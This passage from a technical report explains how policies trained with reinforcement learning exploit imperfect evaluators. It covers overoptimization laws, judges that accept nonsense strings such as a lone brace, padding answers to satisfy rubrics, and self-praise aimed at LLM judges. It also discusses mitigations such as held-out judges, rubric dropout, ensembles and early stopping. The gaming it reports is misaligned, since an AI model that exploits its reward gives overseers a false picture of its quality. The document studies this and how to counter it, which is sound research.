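To measure variety, Roman S counted which reference sentence was closest to each sentence of a text, and compared these counts before and after rewriting. A value of 1 means the mix of styles stayed the same. Random omission barely changed the trained model's score, which was 0.988 without it and 0.990 with it. GPT-4o-mini, which received only a prompt, scored 0.828 but came slightly closer to the reference style on average. No human readers compared the rewrites, but a language model judge preferred the trained models' rewrites to GPT-4o-mini's in 37% to 38% of cases.

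The variety measure also favors a model that changes little, because a lightly edited text keeps the original's mix of styles. The trained models left 42% to 43% of the texts essentially unchanged. The measure excluded those texts, but the models may have edited many of the others only lightly. The experiment didn't test the length, punctuation and name terms one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each helped.

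## How a policy exploits an imperfect evaluator

A good aggregation rule doesn't protect training from errors in the scores. The update makes high-scoring texts more likely whether they are good or the evaluator overrates them.

### High scores contain error

Suppose the score of a text $y$ is the sum of its true quality $q$ and the evaluator's error $e$:

$$s(y) = q(y) + e(y)$$

Here $e$ is only the systematic error, since random noise averages out. Suppose also that quality and error vary independently across the policy's texts, each with a normal distribution and a mean of 0. The expected quality of a text with score $s$ is then

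$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}\; s$$

If quality and evaluator error have equal variance, half of any expected gain in score is error. For example, if both have a standard deviation of 1, scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest-scoring of 16 rewrites is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean score, or 2.50 points, but its quality is on average only 1.25 points above the mean. If the error variance were a quarter of the quality variance, 80% of the expected gain would be quality.

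Reinforcement learning divides its gains in the same way. Under a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the best policy multiplies each text's reference probability by $\exp(s/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If quality and error are normally distributed, this raises average quality by $\mathrm{Var}(q)/\beta$ and average error by $\mathrm{Var}(e)/\beta$. If both variances are 1, each average rises by $1/\beta$ and the KL divergence from the reference model is $1/\beta^2$. The gain in quality is therefore proportional to the square root of the divergence.

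Under these assumptions, further training always improves true quality, but by less than it raises the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive the same formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and point out that it can't fully explain their experiments, where true quality eventually fell. Either the errors didn't have the assumed distribution, or the relationship between score and quality changed as the policy moved towards new kinds of text.

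### Rare but very large errors

Very large errors are rare in a heavy-tailed distribution, but much more common than in a normal distribution. Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that this difference matters a great deal for the KL penalty.

The reason is that the penalty for favoring a rare text depends on how rare it is and not on how much the evaluator overrates it. Suppose a set of overrated texts has probability $p$ under the reference model, and the policy raises it to $v$ while keeping all other texts in proportion. The divergence is

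$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = v \log\frac{v}{p} + (1-v)\log\frac{1-v}{1-p}$$

In the table, $v$ is 0.01, so one text in a hundred is overrated. The table compares a standard normal error with a heavy-tailed error that exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for $t \ge 1$.

| Probability $p$ under the reference model | KL divergence | Rise in average score, normal error | Rise in average score, heavy-tailed error |
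|---|---|---|---|
| One in $10^9$ | 0.15 | 0.06 | 15 |
| One in $10^{18}$ | 0.36 | 0.09 | 15,000 |

When an evaluator's error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality, a policy can raise its average score without limit while barely diverging from the reference policy. A KL penalty therefore does little to restrain the policy, and none of the gain in score comes from higher quality.

This theoretical result is about which policies exist, and training may not find them. A policy that writes a text once in a billion samples will almost certainly not write it in a run of a million rewrites. Scores such as cosine similarity also can't exceed 1, so their errors can't be unlimited. An evaluator can still give its highest score to a rare and worthless text.

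### The overoptimization law of 2022

To measure overoptimization, Gao and colleagues needed a true objective that was easy to compute, so they replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that compared pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons and used them as the evaluators. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each evaluator with PPO.

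The true reward first rose and then fell while the evaluator's score kept rising. The curves fitted the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $R$ is the gain in true reward and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the evaluator. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the true reward peaks at $d = 2.72$ with a gain of 1.36, and returns to zero at $d = 7.39$. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than before training.

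Larger evaluators had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed. Lowering $b$ to 0.4 in the example moves the peak to $d = 4.48$ and raises the gain to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to texts outside the evaluator's training distribution, where its scores no longer track quality. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence, so the larger policy was no more prone to overoptimization.

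Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the true reward still depended only on how far the policy had diverged from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would have. At a given divergence, it also raised the evaluator's score without measurably improving the true reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

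The formula applies only to reinforcement learning. When the researchers instead chose the best of $n$ responses, the true reward followed $d(a - bd)$ and peaked at a much smaller divergence. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be too large or too small for another.

### How much optimization the data can support

The 2022 experiments also varied the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator, but they produced no clear law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They prove that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more on average than

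$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt.

The first limit arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point can favor the best responses only so much. The second comes from the amount of data, since $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy can at most pick the best of those, and the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

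The limit on the gain therefore rises slowly with more data. Increasing $pM$ from 1,000 to a million takes a thousand times as much data and raises the limit by 38%, from $3.9\sigma$ to $5.4\sigma$. The largest divergence worth allowing rises from 7.6 to 14.5. The 2022 law has to be fitted separately for each evaluator, whereas this one relates the best achievable result to the amount of data, though it doesn't describe the decline after the peak.

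Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true objective. They trained smaller evaluators on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons, used each to choose the best of up to 8,192 responses, and recorded the highest true reward its choices reached. For the smallest evaluator, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation across ten training-set sizes, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the difference between these two fits was not statistically significant for this evaluator, though it was for the larger ones. The results therefore support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

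These experiments selected or reweighted the responses of a fixed model, so the law has not been tested on a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The law applies to evaluators that learned from comparisons, but a ready-made style encoder or AI-text detector has no obvious value of $M$, so the designer of the email model can't use the formula to decide how far to train.

### Inputs unlike the evaluator's training data

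An evaluator that is accurate on ordinary texts can fail on strange ones. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven language models that judge whether an answer to a mathematics problem matches a reference answer. They submitted 14 kinds of worthless text in place of answers to 471 problems. One judge accepted a lone opening brace, "{", as correct on 63% of the problems and the words "Thought process:" on 61%. A newer judge with 35 billion parameters accepted the brace on 84.7% but almost none of the other texts. The smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, accepted each text on at most 0.4% of the problems.

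Training can exploit such a flaw only if the policy samples the text that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply two rates into a measure that they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times P(\text{policy writes the string}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it})$$

A string's exposure is the expected number of times it earns a reward per training step. To calculate it, multiply $N$ by the fraction of outputs that contain the string and by the rate at which the judge accepts it. $N$ is the number of outputs per step, here 256. Suppose the policy writes one string in 2% of its outputs and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while a second string appears in 0.5% of outputs and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first has an exposure of 3.1 and the second 1.2, so the policy should learn to exploit the first string sooner, even though the judge accepts the second at a higher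 rate.

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy almost never wrote any of the strings, which appeared in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, and training from it led to no exploitation within 300 steps. To test the prediction, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on its own correct answers, replacing between 0.3% and 4% of the examples with each string. They made three versions, varying which strings replaced more of the examples and which replaced fewer, and then trained them with GRPO using each judge's verdict as the only reward.

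Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the string that took hold first had the highest exposure. It had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and was the policy's most frequent string in only two. Since the planted strings made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in these runs, the researchers repeated the test with two strings that together made up only 3% to 3.8%. The string with the higher exposure took hold first in all six of those runs. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one string by rule, and exposure predicted which string would take hold first in three.

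Exposure also predicts when exploitation begins. In the main runs, a string took hold after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, and the number of steps this took was roughly inversely proportional to the string's exposure. Exposure doesn't predict what happens after that. Once one string fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that string's acceptance rate, so only a string the judge accepts more often still has a positive advantage. In several runs, such a string later replaced the first.

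The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether they used the hard or easy problems, exploitation occurred in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. GRPO's standardization may explain this. In a group of eight outputs, an accepted output has an advantage of 1.73 if two pass, but 0.58 if six do. A worthless string that fools the judge therefore gets about three times as large an advantage on a problem the policy usually fails as on one it usually passes. The hard and easy problems also came from partly different sources, which may account for some of the gap.

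The study covers one small policy and 14 kinds of string that the researchers planted. A larger policy might find loopholes that nobody has listed.

### Length and missing criteria

An evaluator can also fail on text that looks normal. Gao and colleagues give length as a possible example. If longer answers are better throughout the evaluator's training data, the evaluator may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep adding text after the extra length stops helping.

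*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measures this exploitation using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. A language model, the verifier, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it judges to be met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer medical and science questions, once with a weaker verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three leading models from different companies then judged the same answers, without influencing training.

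To track exploitation, the researchers looked at criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but not at the one 25 steps earlier. The last column shows the weighted share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected.

| Verifier and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | New credits rejected during training |
|---|---|---|---|
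| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A verifier that makes random mistakes will wrongly give some new credits even if the policy learns nothing, so the rise in wrong credits under GPT-4o-mini is better evidence of exploitation than the starting level. Results on HealthBench, an outside test that uses medical conversations and rubrics written by physicians, also point to exploitation. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end of training.

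The wrong credits fell into three fairly ordinary kinds. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. For example, an email might be credited with giving the time and place of a meeting when it gives only the time. In about 35%, the verifier credited something the answer only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions.

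Better verification did not solve the length problem, because much of the problem came from the rubrics. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 9% to criteria that check its correctness or penalize unwanted content. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The trained policy's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

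Mahmoud and colleagues note that these figures show a correlation between the rubrics' emphasis and the longer answers. They didn't train on rubrics with more penalties to test the cause. They also trained only once in each setting, and the panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the verifiers' errors.

### Praise aimed at the judge

When a language model is the evaluator, a policy can add text that praises its own answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by building a bias into the reward on purpose. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second checked for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added a bonus:

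$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}$$

The researchers recorded the clean score separately, so they could see when the reward began to diverge from it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on two tasks, following detailed instructions and answering health questions, with four biases. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations of task and bias.

To explain the timing, they measured how the feature related to good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones.

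| Task | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Specific format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise took longest to emerge, perhaps because it was more common in poor answers. Updates that favor good answers would then make self-praise rarer, counteracting the bonus. Within each task, a lower odds ratio went with a later start, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule. The order stayed the same when the researchers changed the bonus to 0.3 or 1.0.

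Self-praise did the most damage, although the policy found it last. On a separate test of instruction following, the score rose from 31.7 to 33.3 after training without a bias, but fell to 23.7 after training with the self-praise bonus. On the health test, it rose from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bias and fell to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. A shorter training run would not have revealed the problem in either task.

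A fixed bonus of 0.5 for one recognizable feature is simpler than a real judge's biases, which may be smaller and overlap. The experiment therefore shows how exploitation develops once a bias exists, but not how often ordinary judges reward self-praise. The clean score also came from a language model with its own biases.

### Loss of diversity

An evaluator that scores one text at a time gives no credit for variety across texts. The expected reward is therefore highest when the policy always writes the top-scoring text for a prompt. A KL penalty counteracts this by making the best possible policy keep some probability on every text that the reference model could write. For two texts $y_1$ and $y_2$, the ratio of their probabilities under that policy is

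$$\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{s(y_1) - s(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

In the novelist experiment, $\beta$ was 0.0005, so a score difference of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by $e^{20}$, or almost 500 million. Training usually stops long before the policy reaches this extreme, but small errors in the scores can still determine which of several good texts the policy learns to produce.

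More than half of the stories from the model that Damani and colleagues trained were ominous, which shows a loss of variety. Readers might like any one of these stories but still dislike getting the same kind so often.

Loss of diversity also limits what the policy can learn later. In one of Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted strings, the judge accepted the second string more often than the first, but the policy had already stopped producing it, so training continued with the first.

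### A blind spot that image evaluators share

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* that image evaluators with quite different purposes share a weakness, so one may not catch what another misses. They trained an image generator with one of three evaluators or with a combination of two. HPS predicts which images people prefer, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM judges whether the image matches the prompt.

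Training with HPS led to garish, oversaturated colors, while training with the other two evaluators led to simple, less varied scenes centered on the requested objects. With all three, the images contained structural artifacts such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

The researchers collected 202 pairs of images to test whether evaluators detect such flaws. The two images in each pair were for the same prompt, but only one had artifacts. The table shows how often each evaluator gave a higher score to the one without artifacts.

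| Evaluator | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score did worse. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score, so within a GRPO group they would often provide no signal against artifacts. Combining HPS with Grounding DINO made training more stable but didn't remove the artifacts, since neither evaluator reliably penalizes them.

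The evidence that training makes images worse overall is less consistent. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates realism, the smaller version of the generator scored 0.355 before training and between 0.410 and 0.481 after training with these rewards. The larger version's score fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with HPS but rose to 0.580 with ORM. GPT-4o may also miss some artifacts, but the ratings suggest that the rewards improved some aspects of the images while leaving their structure unchecked. The email model's evaluators could share a similar weakness, since neither a style encoder nor an AI-text detector is designed to detect false statements in fluent prose.

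### Are weaker evaluators exploited more?

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a policy exploits an image evaluator more when the evaluator is less accurate. They call an evaluator weak if it often fails to predict which of two images people prefer. CLIP predicted 60.3% of these preferences correctly and HPS 72.9%, while the two evaluators they consider strong, ICT and HP, reached 87.6% and 88.5%.

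When Ba and colleagues trained an image generator on CLIP alone, its CLIP score rose by 7.3% over 400 steps. Its ICT score rose by 6.2%, but its HPS score fell by 2.8% and its HP score by 4.4%. This suggests that the policy was partly exploiting CLIP, but we can't tell from a run with one weak evaluator whether a strong one would have done better. They also differentiated through their evaluators, so the result may not carry over to training that uses only scores.

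The rubric experiments compare the verifiers more directly and support the hypothesis. With the same policy, prompts and training settings, the share of newly awarded credits that were wrong grew under GPT-4o-mini but not under GPT-OSS-120B. Overall answer quality fell in all four runs, but by less than half as much with GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger verifier. In the medical runs, quality fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B.

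Lyu and colleagues found the opposite with two mathematics judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9%, compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original judge in only one. Fine-tuning had apparently made the judge worse at rejecting nonsense. It accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%. Both judges trained the same starting policies, so the brace had almost five times the exposure under the fine-tuned judge.

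Across the four main judges, ranking strings by the judge's accuracy placed exploited strings above unexploited ones only 37.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking by exposure did so 97.4% of the time, and ranking by the judge's acceptance rate alone did so 93.7% of the time. The accuracy result depends on few judges, so it isn't good evidence that accurate judges are generally worse. Larger judges weren't necessarily safer either, since the 35-billion-parameter judge accepted the brace far more often than the half-billion-parameter one.

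The two sets of results are compatible because they come from measuring accuracy on different texts. GPT-4o-mini made its errors on answers that the policy was already writing, and between 10% and 20% of its decisions were wrong in the policy's favor, so any update could start to exploit those errors. The mathematics judge made its worst errors on strings that hardly ever appeared in ordinary answers, so they barely affected its accuracy. Those errors mattered only because the researchers had made the strings more common.

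The hypothesis therefore holds if "weak" means that an evaluator often overrates texts the policy is likely to write, but fails if it means low accuracy on a standard test. HPS, for example, has 72.9% accuracy on human preferences but only 53% on the pairs with structural artifacts. Likewise, a detector that scores well on a benchmark of news articles could be easy to exploit if it overrates one kind of email that the policy already sometimes writes.

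## Limiting exploitation and noticing it

A designer can't list in advance every text that an evaluator will overrate, so training needs safeguards that slow exploitation and others that detect it. The designer can't detect exploitation from the reward curve, because reward rises whether the policy is writing better emails or exploiting the evaluators' errors.

### Held-out evaluators

A style encoder's score becomes less reliable evidence about an email once a policy is trained on that score, because training favors emails that the encoder overrates. A high score may then reflect style, encoder error or both. The usual remedy is to check the policy's texts with a held-out evaluator, which plays no part in the reward.

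How well this works depends on whether the two evaluators make the same mistakes. Let $q$ be true quality, and let $e$ and $e'$ be the errors of the training and held-out evaluators. Under the earlier assumptions about normally distributed quality and error, training with a KL penalty raises average quality by $\mathrm{Var}(q)/\beta$ and the training evaluator's average error by $\mathrm{Var}(e)/\beta$. If the same assumptions hold for $e'$, the held-out score rises by

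$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Cov}(e, e')}{\beta}$$

If $\beta$ and all the variances are 1, quality rises by 1 point and the training score by 2. A held-out evaluator with unrelated errors shows the correct gain of 1 point. If its errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the training evaluator's, it shows a gain of 1.6 points. StyleDistance would be a doubtful check on a policy trained with StyleCAV, since the two encoders share training data and their errors may be correlated.

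### A second judge every 20 steps

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a held-out judge throughout training. They used GRPO to train models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical or science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by grading each answer against its rubric. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from a separate benchmark with its own rubrics, and both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another company, graded the answers. Sonnet costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so they used it only for these checks.

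In the medical run with the largest model, both judges' scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score rose to 72%, and the gap between them widened from 29 points to as much as 44. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

A large gap between two judges' scores isn't evidence of exploitation on its own, because one judge may be stricter. Yang and colleagues rely on the direction of the two score curves. If one judge always gives 20 points less than the other, its whole curve is lower, but that constant difference can't make its curve fall while the other rises.

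The stronger judge's scores are still not ground truth, because its errors may change as the policy's writing changes. If Claude Sonnet marked down bulleted lists and the policy wrote more of them, the policy's score would fall even if its answers were no worse. The late outputs make this explanation less likely. Many consisted of repeated headers and placeholder lists with little content, and every late answer in the science run hit the length limit. The study had no human graders to check whether the answers had become worse.

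Both judges also used the same criteria, so neither could penalize faults the rubrics left out. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel changed its preference when it judged without rubrics, so a held-out judge should grade some texts without a rubric.

Choosing a different held-out judge can also change the conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two held-out judges from different model families. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. For open-ended writing such as email, a trainer should therefore compare a held-out judge with human ratings before relying on it.

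### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues also tested rubric dropout as a way to slow exploitation. When a criterion counts at every step, every update can reinforce the same habit, such as opening with a bulleted summary if that always satisfies "well-organized". At each step, rubric dropout removes a new random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with one another.

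Let $d_k$ be the amount that criterion $k$ adds to an answer's lead over its group's average. If training drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the lead $L$ has

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(L) = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 0.6 on a single criterion and another leads by 0.1 on each of six criteria. If each criterion is independently dropped with probability one half, both answers lead by 0.3 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.30 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The noisier reward for the first answer may slow the learning of narrow tricks more than general improvement, though Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

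The table gives the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600, in percent.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

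Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In the 8B science runs, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, 18.0 points with 30% dropped and 16.4 points with 50% dropped. The run without dropout peaked at 67.5%, about ten points above the late average of either dropout run. A trainer who could identify that peak would do better to stop there than to keep training with dropout.

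The smaller gains in the table may be due to chance, because almost every setting had only one run. Yang and colleagues trained only the 4B medical model with 50% dropped twice. One run averaged 26.2. The other averaged 23.1, about the same as without dropout. The 8B science gains of 6 to 7 points are larger than the 3.1-point gap between those two runs, but they also come from single runs.

Near-duplicate criteria make dropout less effective, because one copy can keep rewarding a habit after training drops another. If three criteria reward the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so it removes all three 50% of the time. The paper reports that block dropout beat independent dropout in all six combinations of model and subject. For the 4B medical model, however, that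 result uses only the later of two runs for each method (25.9 against 23.1). In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored higher (26.2 against 25.1).

Two other results suggest that some ways of varying the criteria don't help. On the 8B medical task, dropping 60% of the criteria gave a score of 27.7, slightly below no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0. Yang and colleagues suspect that this weighting increased the pressure on the criteria that the policy was learning to exploit.

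Rubric dropout suits rewards with many overlapping criteria. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria each, while the email reward has only three components. If training dropped the content score for one step, the update could favor rewrites that changed the draft's meaning. Training could instead keep the content score at every step and vary the comparison texts for style, much as Roman S withheld credit for some reference sentences.

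### Averaging several evaluators

An ensemble combines several evaluators of the same quality, usually by averaging their scores. If they make different mistakes, a text that fools one earns less from the average. Suppose each of $n$ evaluators has error variance $s^2$ and each pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, then divides by $n^2$:

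$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1)\, r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With $r = 0.6$ and $n = 4$, the average has 70% of a single evaluator's error variance, and adding more evaluators cannot bring it below 60%. If the errors were independent, the figure for four evaluators would be 25%.

The remaining error matters because optimization searches for it. Afrin and Shihab analyze the simplest case, in which a system samples $K$ texts and picks the one with the highest average score. If the errors are normally distributed with variance $v$, the chosen text's score exceeds its quality on average by at most

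$$\sqrt{2 v \log K}$$

plus any error that is the same for every text on that prompt. Reducing the variance to 70% lowers this limit by 16%. Sampling about 141 texts instead of 32 raises it back to where it was.

Afrin and Shihab then tested real reward models, choosing among 32 texts and measuring quality with a held-out reward model. Four evaluators from three model families reduced error variance only as much as about 1.5 independent ones would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 in the formula. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent votes.

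The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because errors in the held-out model look like errors that all four evaluators share. Suppose the four evaluators and the held-out model all have independent errors with variance 1. Subtracting the held-out model's score from each evaluator's gives four apparent errors with variance 2 and correlation 0.5. The ensemble would then seem equivalent to 1.6 independent evaluators, when it is equivalent to four. Comparing with two held-out measures whose errors are independent removes this distortion, but Afrin and Shihab could confirm the correction only on simulated data.

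In the same test, with four evaluators instead of one, the scores overstated the quality of the chosen texts by 33% less for one text generator and 46% less for another. The choices themselves improved less, with the gap in quality between the chosen text and the best available one shrinking by only 10% and 16%.

A second test used 120 mathematics problems with 32 attempted solutions each. A simple average of five evaluators chose a correct solution for 10.0% of the problems, and the best single evaluator did so for 7.5%. Other rules, including taking the lowest score and weighting evaluators by their error patterns, reached between 9.2% and 10.8%, which was not reliably different from the simple average. At least one of the 32 solutions was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so every rule failed on most of the problems that had a correct solution to choose.

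These tests only involved choosing among texts from fixed models. Reinforcement learning can move the policy towards texts that fool all the evaluators, as happened in an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. Four language models judged solutions to school mathematics problems. One was the current policy, and the other three were frozen models from different developers. The reward was the average log-probability of answering "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy first improved and then collapsed while the reward kept rising, as also happened when the policy was the only judge.

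An average of log-probabilities should be fairly hard to exploit, because a low probability from one evaluator lowers it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.99 and the fourth gives 0.01, the average log-probability is the same as if all four had given 0.31. The policy still found patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

Disagreement among evaluators can't reveal errors that they share. Suppose three style encoders all score an email 0.1 higher than expected. Their scores would be the same whether the email was better than expected or all three had overrated it. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never distinguish these cases, so a penalty for disagreement doesn't discourage shared errors. Finding them requires an outside measure of quality.

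The members of an ensemble should differ in more than their random starting values. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which ensembles of separately pretrained reward models were harder to exploit than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even the separately pretrained models shared some errors that the policy could exploit.

### What a KL penalty can guarantee

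A KL penalty doesn't need a better evaluator, because it limits how far the policy moves. If true quality runs from 0 to 1 and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is $D$, Pinsker's inequality gives

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q]\,\big| \le \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

At $D = 0.02$, average quality can't have fallen by more than 0.10, however bad the evaluator is. This is true even if rare, wildly overrated texts have inflated the average reward. The same inequality prevents average quality from rising by more than 0.10.

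The guarantee disappears at the divergences where training usually achieves something. At $D = 2$ the limit is 1, which allows any change. A 130-token email reaches $D = 2.6$ if the divergence averages 0.02 per token. Above $D = 2$, the penalty may still help keep the text fluent and varied, but it no longer guarantees anything about quality.

The penalty also can't distinguish desirable changes from exploitation. A reference model that writes generic prose assigns a low probability both to a person's unusual greeting and to three sign-offs, so the penalty discourages both.

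Choosing $\beta$ well requires some measure of the true objective, which the novelist experiment lacked. Even with a well-chosen $\beta$, the penalty may have little more effect than stopping training earlier, as in Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments.

### Knowing when to stop

Early stopping saves the policy as it was before the true objective began to decline. If nobody observes that objective, the reward curve alone doesn't show when to stop. In the medical run with the held-out judge, the training judge's score kept rising after the held-out judge's score peaked at step 240.

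The stopping point from one run is an unreliable guide to when to stop another. In Wang, Hao and colleagues' experiments with deliberately biased judges, exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478, depending on the task and the bias. A trainer therefore needs regular measurements from a held-out evaluator or from people.

The email model produces 1,024 rewrites per step. Suppose a held-out judge costs 20 times as much per rewrite as the training evaluators combined. Grading 200 rewrites with it every 20 steps would add about 20% to the cost of evaluation. However, if each verdict is pass or fail and about half pass, random sampling alone gives the measured pass rate a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A single check could not reliably detect a two-point decline, though several checks together might.

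Picking the checkpoint with the highest held-out score also biases that score slightly upward. Suppose 30 checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring checkpoint will, on average, appear about one point better than it is. Grading it again on new prompts removes this bias, but not the held-out evaluator's systematic errors.

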